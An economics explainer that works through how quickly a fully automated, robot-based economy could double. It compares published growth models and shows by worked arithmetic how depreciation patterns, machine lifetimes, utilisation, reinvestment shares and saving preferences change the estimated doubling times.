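The lower limit depends on which capital we count as necessary. To keep growing, an automated economy needs more factories, machine tools, mines, power stations and freight vehicles, but it needs more houses only if the number of people living in them grows too.

If we leave an asset out of capital, we must also leave out the output it produces. Suppose that $150,000 of the $450,000 per worker is housing, which provides $15,000 a year in rent. (National accounts include an estimated rent for people who own their homes.) Removing both leaves $135,000 of output and, with the robot, $330,000 of capital. A rises from 0.31 to 0.41, and the doubling time falls from 2.7 years to 2 years. Removing the housing but keeping the rent would make A too high, at 0.45.

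The robot's price also has to be per worker-equivalent. If our $30,000 robot could run for 8,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, it would cost $7,500 per worker-equivalent. Under fixed proportions, this would shorten the doubling time by only about eight weeks, because the cost of the workplace stays the same. If we instead calculated the doubling time from the wage divided by the robot's price, it would fall to about a quarter of its previous length.

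### How growth models make the conversion

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early estimate of growth with machines that can replace human labour. Its model, like those of Davidson, of Erdil and Besiroglu, and of Trammell and Korinek, treats the economy as a whole instead of following individual industries. The models make different assumptions about what drives growth, so their growth rates are not repeated measurements of the same quantity.

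| Source | Production function | Values used | Growth rate | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Technology × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02, where M is ordinary computers | Computer prices halve every two years; technology improves 1% a year; population grows 1.5% a year | 0.45 per year | Machines replace people perfectly; elasticity of one between labour and other inputs |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Technology × L^0.7 × K^0.3 | $15,000 per AI worker; $70 trillion of capital; 180 million workers; $20 trillion of output | 0.30 per year at s = 0.2 | AI replaces people perfectly; elasticity of one between AI workers and other capital |
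| Trammell and Korinek | Several, including Cobb-Douglas with robots | Robot price left as a symbol | sA, before depreciation, when technology is constant | Robots replace people perfectly in the Cobb-Douglas version |
| Davidson | A range of existing growth models | Vary by model | Typically above 30% a year | Capital replaces labour very effectively |

The main model in Erdil and Besiroglu uses the Cobb-Douglas conversion derived above, with α standing for labour's exponent instead of capital's. The best division of investment is 70% for AI workers and 30% for other capital, which gives:

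g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

With a $15,000 AI worker and 20% of output reinvested, the growth rate g is 0.30 per year and the economy doubles in 2.3 years. If it reinvested all its output, it would double in five and a half months. Both figures ignore depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu find that with depreciation of about 30% a year, the economy would have to reinvest 40% of output instead of 20% to grow at the same rate.

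In the model, as in our example, each AI worker has very little equipment. If 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital, a $15,000 AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital. Today, $70 trillion of capital divided among 180 million workers is about $389,000 each, roughly 60 times as much.

Under fixed proportions, the same data give much slower growth. Equipping 180 million AI workers takes $70 trillion of other capital plus $2.7 trillion for the workers themselves, so A is 20/72.7, or 0.275 per year. With a fifth of output reinvested, the economy grows at 0.055 per year and doubles in 12.6 years, before depreciation. Making the AI workers free raises the growth rate only to 0.057. To grow by 30% over a year, the economy would have to reinvest about 95% of its output and have no depreciation. The prediction of explosive growth at ordinary saving rates therefore depends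 at least as much on producing more without adding equipment as on cheap AI. Counting only the capital that industry needs would raise the growth rate, but even halving the $70 trillion would raise it to only about 0.11 per year.

The Cobb-Douglas result is also sensitive to the price of the AI worker. The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing about $100,000. If every AI worker had one, the growth rate at s = 0.2 would fall from 0.30 to about 0.07. They also consider a higher estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, which would raise the $15,000 to $150,000. The economy would then have to reinvest all its output to reach 0.30. They do not strongly endorse the calculation because of its many simplifications.

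In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, output is AK plus a contribution from human labour, where K includes both robots and equipment. A therefore reflects how much equipment each robot needs, but the model doesn't represent that amount separately. Calculating a doubling time from the model requires an estimate of A from another source.

They describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray that adds a condition on how robots are made. If making robots always depends on human labour, output eventually reaches a ceiling, however much capital there is. Growth can continue only if, with enough capital, one additional unit of robot work in the robot industry can produce more than one unit of new robot work. If it can, the economy eventually grows like an AK economy, at a rate proportional to its saving. We can't tell whether the condition holds from today's price for a robot, which includes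 the wages of the people who build it.

Hanson gets rapid growth mainly from falling computer prices. The exponents in his model add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. Growth from accumulating more machines would eventually die out if nothing else improved. Once machines do the work of people, the steady growth rate in his model is:

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.45 per year

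The 0.01 is the improvement in general technology, the 0.347 is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, and the 0.27 is the combined exponent on labour and ordinary computers. The economy doubles in 18 months, compared with 16 years before machines take over. Hanson's 0.45 is a continuous rate, equivalent to 57% a year compounded. (Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of his paper gives 40%.)

The formula includes the rate at which computer prices fall, but not the price itself. If prices stopped falling, the growth rate would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3% a year, almost exactly what it was before. A cheap machine at a constant price would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Hanson's 18-month doubling time therefore can't be checked against a robot's payback period. His model also leaves out depreciation and treats new machines as available immediately. The result is very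 sensitive to the exponents. Raising them by a fifth, so that they add up to 0.92, cuts the doubling time to less than six months.

The revised version of Trammell and Korinek shows the same sensitivity with land, which nobody can manufacture. If land receives 5% of income, steady growth is 20 times the rate of technological improvement, compared with 1.5 times before automation, when capital receives about a third of income. With technology improving at 1% a year, automation would therefore raise growth from 1.5% to 20%. Land would only gradually slow an economy that starts with plenty of it, so the economy could grow at the faster AK rate first and at this long-run rate later.

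More broadly, Davidson reports that growth models designed for the recent past typically predict growth above 30% a year once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. The agreement among many models is a good reason to take this feedback loop seriously, but we can't infer from it how much equipment a robot needs. In our example, that amount determines whether the doubling time is eight months or 33 months.

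### Robots, physical output and GDP

Under fixed proportions, with constant prices and a constant reinvestment share, the number of robots, the stock of equipment and physical output all double together. Otherwise, their doubling times can differ.

In Hanson's model, the number of machine workers grows at 0.80 per year, which is the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall. Machine workers double in about ten months, while output doubles in 18 months. Each generation of machines works with less equipment than the one before and adds less to output, so an estimate of how fast robots multiply would overstate economic growth.

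Output of consumer goods can also grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can make more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people. Ignoring depreciation, consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is capital's exponent in the production function for consumer goods. If α is one third and capital doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years.

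If statisticians continually update the price weights in GDP, its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose machine-made goods double every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.693 per year, while the supply of human services stays constant, and each receives half of all spending. GDP then grows at half of 0.693, or about 0.35 per year, and doubles in two years.

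Whether that continues depends on how people spend their money as goods become cheaper. If they keep spending half of it on machine-made goods, GDP goes on doubling every two years. If they treat goods and services as poor substitutes, spending shifts towards services. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between the two, machine-made goods account for only a ninth of spending after three years. GDP is then growing at a rate that would double it in nine years, while factory output still doubles every year. With an elasticity above one, spending shifts towards machine-made goods, and the doubling time of GDP approaches one year. Trammell and Korinek report a similar result from a model by Nordhaus with computer-made and ordinary goods.

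GDP also includes spending on new machines. In an economy that reinvests nine tenths of its output, machines and factories make up most of GDP, so GDP grows at nearly the same rate as physical output. The two growth rates differ widely when people consume most of the output and want things that machines can't supply.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a related difficulty with counting AI systems as additional workers. If the human population doubled, output could double because twice as many people would be buying the same things. AI workers add to production without adding people who consume, so if GDP doesn't count what the AI systems themselves use, the additional goods have to go to the existing population. Producing better things for the same people may be harder than producing more of the same for a larger population. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this and expect it to make explosive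 growth significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. But they also point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without new technology, given enough resources.

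## How depreciation enters, and how long machines last

The formula g = sA − δ assumes that old machines are no more likely to fail than new ones. This suits machines that fail mainly by accident, but many machines work at close to full output and then fail at a fairly predictable age. Economists call this one-hoss-shay depreciation, after the carriage in an Oliver Wendell Holmes poem that runs perfectly for a hundred years and then falls apart all at once.

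The two patterns can give very different doubling times for machines with the same average life. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, has a net output of $40,000 a year and lasts five years on average, and its owner reinvests all the net output. The output-capital ratio A is then 0.4 per year. If the fleet loses a constant fraction each year, the depreciation rate is one divided by the average life, or 0.20 per year, so the fleet grows at 0.20 per year and doubles in 3.5 years. If every machine instead works at full output for exactly five years, the fleet doubles in 2.2 years.

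### The growth equation for a fixed life

Let L be the life of a machine in years (no longer the number of workers), and let I be the owner's present rate of spending on new machines. If spending grows steadily at rate g, then spending a years ago was I × e^(−ga). Every machine bought in the last L years still works and every older one has gone, so adding up the purchases of the last L years gives the fleet's value at original prices:

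K = I × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

With full reinvestment, spending equals net output, so I = AK. Substituting this and cancelling K gives:

1 = A(1 − e^(−gL)) / g

The right-hand side is the lifetime output of one dollar's worth of machinery, with later output discounted at the growth rate. With full reinvestment, the growth rate is therefore also the rate of return on a machine. If the owner reinvests only a share s of the output, sA replaces A.

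*On the Dynamic Programming approach to economic models governed by DDE's* describes an AK economy of this kind with a delay differential equation (DDE). Capital grows by today's investment minus the investment made one machine lifetime ago. If nothing is consumed, steady growth in that model satisfies the same condition.

We can find g by repeated substitution, since ordinary algebra can't isolate it. We rewrite the equation as g = A(1 − e^(−gL)), start with g = A on the right, and substitute each result back in. In the example, this gives 0.346, 0.329, 0.323 and 0.320, and settles at 0.319, which means a doubling time of 2.2 years.

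As g approaches zero, (1 − e^(−gL))/g approaches L, and the equation becomes AL = 1. The fleet can therefore grow only if AL is greater than 1, which is also the condition for constant losses with δ = 1/L. The choice between the two patterns affects how fast a fleet grows, but not whether it can grow.

| A (per year) | Life (years) | AL | Growth rate, constant loss | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate, fixed life | Doubling time (years) |
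|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | no growth | 0 | no growth |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 13.9 | 0.093 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Just above break-even, a fleet with fixed lives grows almost twice as fast as one with constant losses. The row with A = 0.50 describes the robot company from the earlier example. If its robots all last exactly ten years, the fleet doubles in 1.40 years, compared with 1.39 years if they never wore out.

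### Why a growing fleet loses fewer machines

In a fast-growing fleet, most machines are young. If machines last five years and the fleet grows at a rate of 0.32 per year, 34% of them are less than a year old and only 10% are in their final year. Machines retire at a rate of 8% of the fleet per year, and subtracting 0.08 from A gives the growth rate of 0.32. In a fleet of constant size, a fifth of the machines would be in each year of life, and the retirement rate would be 20%.

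If machines fail at a constant rate and last five years on average, 63% fail within five years, and the rest last long enough to bring up the average. In a growing fleet, the survivors' later output doesn't make up for the early failures, because the owner could have reinvested the earlier output in machines that would by then have produced more machines.

If machines last exactly L years and the capital stock grows steadily at rate g, the retirement rate is g/(e^(gL) − 1). For five-year machines at 3% growth, this is 18.5%, close to the 20% given by δ = 1/L. The retirement rate falls as growth rises, so a rate measured accurately in today's economy can be more than twice the rate for the same machines in a fast-growing one.

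Faster growth also lowers the share of spending that goes on replacement. If machines last five years, 86% of purchases replace retired machines at 3% growth, but only 20% do at a growth rate of 0.32. The 86% figure is in line with Binder's observation that most reinvestment today goes on replacement.

These figures apply to a fleet that has been growing steadily for some time, whereas a new fleet has no old machines. If a company begins with 100 new five-year machines and A = 0.4, nothing retires for five years, and the fleet grows at 0.40 per year to 739. The original 100 then retire together. Over the next five years the growth rate falls from 0.34 to 0.31, and it later settles near 0.32. Boucekkine, del Río and colleagues (2000), in *Vintage Capital and the Dynamics of the AK Model*, call such fluctuations replacement echoes. The standard AK model has none, because its losses don't depend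 on the age of the machines. The growth of a young robot fleet should therefore slow when the first large group of robots retires.

Real machines often have both a maximum age and a risk of accidents. A 2025 survey, *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, presents a model that tracks capital by age and includes both. In steady growth, g plus the accident rate replaces g in the fixed-life equation, so g falls by the accident rate. If accidents destroy 5% of the five-year machines each year, the growth rate falls from 0.32 to 0.27 and the doubling time rises to 2.6 years.

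The fixed-life equation works only if A is output divided by the cost of the machines when new. Companies usually write machines down as they age, even if the machines still produce as much as when they were new. In a fleet of constant size, with equal write-downs each year, machines that last five years have an average book value of half their original cost. Dividing output by book value would give an A of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and a doubling time of less than 11 months instead of 26. *The AI industrial explosion* takes capital from tables that already subtract depreciation and pairs it with yearly depreciation rates, which is consistent.

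### Wear that depends on hours of use

Many estimates for automated economies assume that machines will run around the clock, which would wear some parts out sooner. A gearbox lasts for a certain number of working hours, so running it longer each day brings its replacement forward, while a factory roof weathers at the same speed whether the factory runs for one shift or three.

Suppose the owner runs equipment for u times as many hours as before, and output rises in proportion. With full reinvestment and constant losses, the growth rate is:

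- uA − δ if wear depends on age
- uA − uδ if wear depends on use

With A = 0.4 and δ = 0.10, doubling the hours machines run raises the growth rate from 0.30 to 0.70 if wear depends on age, and to 0.60 if it depends on use.

For a machine that lasts a fixed number of working hours, longer days raise A and shorten L by the same factor, so AL stays the same. Running the five-year machine four times as long each day would cut its life to 15 months and the fleet's doubling time to exactly a quarter, from 2.2 years to six and a half months. But if a machine can't earn back its cost within its working hours, longer days won't help, because they only use up the same hours sooner. Longer days can make an unprofitable machine profitable if it wears out with age rather than use.

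*The AI industrial explosion* assumes that all wear depends on age. It estimates that if wear rose with output instead, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at "emergency" utilisation, where plants run around the clock but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week, with no downtime, the growth rate would be about 9 points lower. With free labour, the uncorrected rates are 0.85 and 1.38 per year, so the correction lengthens the doubling times by only about nine days and 13 days.

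The formulas above roughly reproduce both corrections. Treating the economy as a single capital stock that depreciates at 8% a year gives reductions of 2.8 and 8.9 points. The effects are small because depreciation is small compared with growth. Actual depreciation probably falls between the two assumptions, since structures and pipelines deteriorate mainly through weather and corrosion, while machinery with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to use.

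### Why obsolescence is different

Owners also scrap machines that still work, which is called obsolescence. A new machine may do the same job with less electricity or fewer faults, so replacing the old one saves money. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, bases its depreciation rates on the ages at which owners retire assets, and those ages reflect obsolescence as well as wear.

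A model that holds technology fixed should leave out obsolescence. Any replacement would be identical to the old machine, so the owner would have no reason to scrap a machine that still worked. Including obsolescence in depreciation would count the cost of discarding old machines without the benefit of better new ones.

Suppose A is 0.3 per year and owners usually scrap a machine after four years, although it could work for ten. With a four-year life, the constant-loss formula gives a growth rate of 0.05 per year and a doubling time of 14 years. With a ten-year life, it gives 0.20 per year and 3.5 years. The choice of lifetime can be especially important for AI servers, whose owners may replace them long before they stop working.

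A model that includes technological progress should include both early retirement and the lower price or higher output of new machines. An estimate that includes falling prices but keeps every machine for its full physical life may be wrong, because some machines will stop covering their running costs before they wear out.

Binder's model holds technology fixed but uses the measured depreciation rates in full. He acknowledges that obsolescence is a large share of them, so on this point his growth rates are somewhat too low. If half of an average depreciation rate of 8% were obsolescence, removing it would raise his growth rate at today's utilisation from 0.61 to 0.65 and shorten the doubling time by less than four weeks.

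### Combining assets with different lives

A workplace combines tools that last a few years with buildings that last decades. In the US data that *The AI industrial explosion* uses, equipment typically depreciates at 10% to 20% a year and structures at 2% to 4%. Rates therefore differ widely between industries. The rate is around 3% for utilities, which own mostly power plants and transmission lines, and above 15% for electronics manufacturing.

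When each type of asset depreciates at a constant rate, the combined rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by each type's share of the capital stock. If half the capital is structures depreciating at 3% a year and half is equipment depreciating at 15%, then $100 of capital loses $1.50 of structures and $7.50 of equipment in a year, a combined rate of 9%. With A = 0.4 and full reinvestment, the growth rate is 0.4 − 0.09 = 0.31.

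Averaging the lives of the assets makes the depreciation rate too low. Structures last 33 years and equipment just under seven, so the average is 20 years, which implies a rate of 5%. Weighting the two depreciation rates by yearly spending instead of by capital makes the result too high, because short-lived assets need replacing more often. In an economy growing at 3% a year with this mix of capital, equipment would account for three quarters of investment, and the weighted rate would be 12%.

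Assets with fixed lives need a different formula. An asset with life L_i requires yearly spending of g/(1 − e^(−gL_i)) per dollar of stock to replace retirements and keep growing at rate g. Weighting each asset's requirement by its share of the stock, w_i, and setting the total equal to output gives:

A = Σ w_i × g / (1 − e^(−gL_i))

If A is 0.4 and the capital is half five-year equipment and half 30-year buildings, the growth rate is 0.365 and the doubling time is 1.9 years. Using constant losses of 1/5 and 1/30 would give 2.4 years. At the faster rate, almost none of the buildings are old enough to retire, so their replacement costs practically nothing. Both calculations assume that the economy keeps the same mix of assets as it grows. (Binder's full input-output model applies separate rates to the assets of each industry.)

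### Why fast growth favours cheap, short-lived equipment

It makes little sense to pay extra for long-lasting buildings if almost none reach old age while they still matter. Part 3 of Binder's series points out that an economy doubling every year would grow more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all that time.

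Suppose a company can choose between two versions of a machine, each with a net output of $40,000 a year. The durable version costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while the cheap one costs $80,000 and lasts five. At an interest rate of 5%, the yearly cost of owning and eventually replacing the machine is about $6,400 for the durable version and $18,100 for the cheap one, so the company should buy the durable version.

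In a fleet that reinvests everything, the comparison reverses. The durable machines have an A of 0.4 and a growth rate of 0.40, so they double in 1.7 years. The cheap ones have an A of 0.5 and a growth rate of 0.45, so they double in just under 1.6. A 20% saving on the price is worth more here than 25 extra years of life. The cheap machines become the better choice above an interest rate of about 32% a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 2.2 years.

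Binder applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He assumes that today's designs are the best available at an interest rate of about 5%. At that rate, a design that needs $99 of capital instead of $100 saves 5 cents a year in interest. It must also add about 5 cents a year in replacement costs, or firms would already have adopted it. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, a dollar tied up in equipment could earn about 80 cents a year elsewhere, so the same design would save 80 cents a year and still add only about 5 cents in replacement costs.

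This argument shows which direction designs should move in, but not how far they can go. Wear increases faster as designers remove more material, and some parts can't shrink at all, because a foundation has to carry its load and a power line its current. Binder therefore tries several limits. He regards a uniform 10% reduction in capital as probably conservative. A more aggressive version sets a separate engineering limit for each type of asset and raises the growth rate from 0.68 per year to slightly less than 0.85, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to about ten. Roughly half the gain comes from cheaper buildings and other structures.

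Binder isn't sure that those engineering limits are achievable. The AI model Claude estimated them by judging which components of each asset had room for redesign, without measurements of actual redesigns to support them. He calls the result without any limits "probably very unrealistic." This uncertainty matters less once he adds his other changes to production methods. The combined growth rate is then 1.28 per year with his central assumption about durability and 1.41 with the engineering limits, so the doubling times differ by less than three weeks.

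## How much of the output is reinvested

Most headline doubling times, including Binder's one year, are calculated by assuming that the economy reinvests everything it produces (s = 1). Forethought makes the same assumption when it divides the capital in US manufacturing by a year's manufacturing output, which treats every dollar of output as a dollar of new capital. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that only a small fraction of today's physical capital is used to make more of it.

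Lower shares can make a large difference. With plants running around the clock, and before construction delays, *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.79 per year at full reinvestment, which means doubling in ten and a half months. If we treat the economy as a single capital stock depreciating at 8% a year, A is 0.87. If people went on consuming about four-fifths of output, as they do today, the growth rate would be:

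g = 0.2 × 0.87 − 0.08 = 0.094 per year

The economy would then take 7.4 years to double, more than eight times as long. Today's share may be even lower than a fifth. The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* puts US private investment at about 18% of GDP, with only 13% of GDP going to structures, equipment and housing. At 13%, the doubling time would be 21 years.

### Saving before or after depreciation

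Some sources measure the reinvestment share after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines, instead of before, as s does. If we write n for the share measured after depreciation, the growth rates are:

Share of output before depreciation: g = sA − δ

Share of output after depreciation: g = n(A − δ)

For the robot company, with A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the gap between the two widens as the share falls.

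| Share reinvested | Growth rate, before depreciation | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate, after depreciation | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 0.275 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 4.6 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 0.025 | 28 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 0 | no growth | 0.08 | 8.7 |

The share of gross output reinvested is s = n + (1 − n)δ/A, where n is the share of output reinvested after subtracting depreciation, δ is the depreciation rate and A is output per unit of capital. If depreciation is 20% of output, saving half of what remains after depreciation is the same as saving 60% of gross output.

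If a source doesn't state whether the reinvested share is of output before or after depreciation, comparing its doubling times at two different shares can show which it is. If halving the share exactly doubles the doubling time, the share is of output after depreciation. If the doubling time more than doubles, the share is of output before depreciation.

In an article for AI Frontiers, Binder states that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and that the goods and services going to people would double at the same pace. Doubling in 20 months, or 1.67 years, implies a growth rate of 0.693/1.67, or 0.416 per year. If half means half of output after depreciation, full reinvestment would give twice that rate, 0.83 per year, and a doubling time of ten months. If it means half of output before depreciation, and capital depreciates at 8% a year, full reinvestment would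 give 0.91 per year and a doubling time of nine months.

The first reading fits better. Binder's growth rates for plants running around the clock are 0.79 a year with the cost of robots and computing included and 0.85 with free labour. Halving either rate gives a doubling time of 20 to 21 months. The first reading also matches his example of two countries, where saving half appears to halve the growth rate. But the match isn't conclusive, since longer running hours combined with construction delays could also produce a rate near 0.83. The 20 months can't come from the article's headline figure of one doubling a year, because halving that growth rate would give 24 months.

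### Deriving the share from people's preferences

Economists often calculate how much people would choose to save instead of assuming a share. The standard method goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. In its simplest modern form, the answer is a growth rate:

g = (r − ρ)/θ

Here r is the return on capital, the yearly gain from owning a machine after replacing what wears out. In an economy with a constant A, r equals A − δ, which is also the growth rate at full reinvestment. For the robot company, r is 0.40 per year.

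The second term, ρ, is impatience, the rate at which people discount a benefit because it comes later. At ρ = 0.1, a benefit a year away counts about 90% as much as the same benefit now. The risk of never receiving the benefit has the same effect, so a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends all consumption would also add 0.1 to ρ.

The third term, θ, is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. People with a high θ see little point in consuming less today so that their much richer future selves can consume more.

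To see why these terms produce the rule, suppose the robot company's owner is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or invest it for a year. With r = 0.40, ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, the dollar grows to $1.49. Impatience reduces the value of each future dollar to 90% of what it would be today. If the owner's consumption is growing at 0.20 per year, being richer reduces the value again, to 74%. Multiplying 1.49 by 0.90 and 0.74 gives almost exactly 1, so the owner gains nothing by moving the dollar either way. If consumption were growing more slowly, the future dollar would be worth more and the owner would save more, which would speed up growth. The rule gives the growth rate at which the owner has no reason to change:

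g = (0.40 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.20 per year

The company doubles in 3.5 years. Its owner reinvests g/r of output after depreciation, which is 0.20/0.40, or half.

When ρ is small compared with r, the share of output reinvested after depreciation is roughly 1/θ. With θ = 1 and no impatience (ρ = 0), however, the rule implies reinvesting everything forever and never consuming, and with a lower θ it can imply saving more than total output.

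The same preferences imply much less growth in an ordinary economy. With ρ = 0.02 and θ = 1.5, the rule gives growth of 2% a year at a return of 5%, and 38% at a return of 59%. If people respond to returns in this way, today's saving share is a poor guide to saving in an automated economy. Whether they would is uncertain, since nobody has observed a whole society choosing how much to save at a lasting return of 59%.

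### Binder's estimates with consumption

*The AI industrial explosion* applies the Ramsey rule to growth rates that already allow for labour costs, more expensive mining and construction delays. For plants running around the clock with realistic downtime, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. With no downtime, the growth rate falls from 0.95 to 0.57 per year and the doubling time rises from nine months to 1.2 years.

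We can recover the preferences behind these figures from the results themselves. Between Binder's slowest and fastest cases, the return rises by 0.50 and the growth rate by 0.34, so θ is about 0.50/0.34, or 1.5. Substituting that back into the rule gives ρ of about 0.1. These round values reproduce the whole set:

| Use of equipment | Growth rate, everything reinvested | Binder's rate with consumption | (r − 0.1)/1.5 | Share reinvested after depreciation |
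|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.233 | 52% |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 55% |
| Around the clock, with downtime | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.327 | 55% |
| 168 hours a week, no downtime | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.567 | 60% |

The third row differs in the last digit, which is within rounding. An unrounded return of 0.587, for example, would give 0.325.

Binder reports that estimates of θ for this kind of problem range from about 1 to 2. He cites Drupp and colleagues' survey of more than 200 economists, in which the most common answer was 1 and the mean was 1.35. He gives no comparable range for ρ, but notes that existential risk, political instability or the chance of catastrophic disruption could make it large enough to matter. The next table shows the doubling time in years for a return of 0.59 and a range of preferences.

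| Impatience and risk (ρ) | θ = 1 | θ = 1.35 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With θ between 1 and 2 and ρ no higher than 0.1, consumption lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to at most 2.8. The doubling time could reach almost five years if people thought there was a serious chance of losing everything within a few years.

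Patient people might accept a high saving share because the sacrifice would be short. Suppose two economies start at the same size with a return of 0.80 per year. One reinvests half its output after depreciation and the other reinvests 80%. The second consumes 40% as much as the first initially, but overtakes it after 3.8 years. After ten years, it consumes more than four times as much.

Binder puts little weight on his Ramsey figures. In the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, he writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy changing this fast. The Ramsey rule describes a single planner choosing for an isolated economy. Growth models often simplify in a similar way. In GATE, a model that links AI investment to automation and growth, a "representative agent" makes the saving and investment decisions, according to the podcast episode *Techno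 Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. This agent is one imagined household standing in for everyone, so such a model can't show what happens when some people own the machines and others don't.

### Who would buy all the output?

A common objection is that output can't grow faster than people's wants, because firms produce things only if somebody eventually wants them. On this view, an economy that doubled every month would run out of buyers for its cars.

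Machine owners would buy much of the output from one another. If an economy produces $100 of goods and reinvests $80, the owners buy $80 of machines, power stations and factory buildings, and households buy the other $20 of goods. When people can't use more consumer goods, factories can make more machines instead, which raises the reinvestment share. Growth slows only if the owners also stop wanting machines.

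That could happen if machines were valuable only for the consumer goods they would eventually make. In the Ramsey rule, people who have almost everything they want have a very high θ. With θ = 10, a return of 0.59 and ρ = 0.1, the economy would take 14 years to double. The objection is therefore strongest when everyone, including the owners, runs out of uses for wealth.

Most people's wants are still far from met. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is at least 3.3 doublings. This estimate excludes anything people can't buy today. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. If the range of goods never changed, people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they wanted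 and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, new kinds of goods kept appearing, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this pattern to continue, though he thinks it could go either way.

New goods address the worry about demand, but they don't necessarily speed up growth. Binder expects valuable new consumer goods to lower the saving share, because people would want to buy them now. If people expected the best goods to arrive later, they would have a reason to save more.

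Another version of the objection is that if machines replace workers, the workers lose their wages and can't buy what the machines produce. In the podcast interview *Alex Imas*, the University of Chicago economist describes what would have to happen for this to shrink the economy. Income would have to move from workers, who spend most of any additional dollar, to owners, who spend less of it. The owners would have to stop wanting more goods. Interest rates would have to hit a floor, so that the owners' savings didn't turn into investment. Finally, central banks and governments would have to fail to make up the missing demand. Imas concludes that AI probably won't reduce growth, because so many conditions would have to hold together.

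The interest-rate condition looks especially hard to meet in a fully automated economy, because investors who can earn 59% a year from machines would build them without a negative interest rate. With returns that high, moving income to people who consume less of it would raise the reinvestment share and speed up growth, however bad it might be for workers.

Imas also doubts that rich people would run out of wants. He argues that people value some goods because others can't have them, and that they seek status and meaning as well as pleasure. His host Andrey Fradkin suggests that people might take on enormous projects such as exploring space. Such spending would keep demand high, but it counts as consumption in the growth formula because spaceships and status symbols don't build more factories.

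### Competition between owners

Even if most owners wanted to consume more, those who reinvested most would own a growing share of the capital. Suppose half of the capital belongs to owners who reinvest everything and grow at 0.80 per year, and the other half to owners who reinvest half and grow at 0.40. The economy starts by growing at 0.60 per year. After five years, the first group owns 88% of the capital and growth has risen to 0.75, although no owner reinvests a larger fraction than before. If the first group began with only 1% of the capital, it would own half after eleven and a half years.

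*The AI industrial explosion* applies this reasoning to firms competing for market share, countries competing for power and individuals competing for position. This is a good argument that a low average share of output reinvested would be unstable, but it holds only if the most aggressive investors keep their property and continue to reinvest. Heirs may prefer to spend, and governments can tax or seize capital.

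Military competition can also raise or lower reinvestment, depending on how soon a country expects war. A country that expects war in ten years has a strong reason to build factories first, while one that expects it next year needs weapons now, and weapons can't be used to produce more machines. Binder expects an arms race to drive saving very high, which seems right only while the countries involved still have time to recoup the output they put into new factories.

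Governments could also agree to hold growth down. Binder thinks regulation will certainly slow deployment but that stopping it would be very hard. If one US state banned the robots, the factories could move next door. If the United States refused them while China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. An agreement between the two countries would still have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology. Vasco Grilo, who reposted a podcast episode with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism applies to the reinvestment share, because input-output tables record how much an economy could reinvest but don't show how much its owners would choose to.

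### Taxes and ownership

A tax on machine income lowers owners' return. If the government takes 30% of income after depreciation and people consume the proceeds, the return falls from 0.59 to 0.41. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, growth falls from 0.33 to 0.21 per year and the doubling time rises from 2.1 to 3.3 years. Growth would stop at a tax rate of 83%. If a state-owned investment fund used the revenue to buy machines instead, the tax need not reduce the reinvestment share, and the public would own part of the growing stock of machines.

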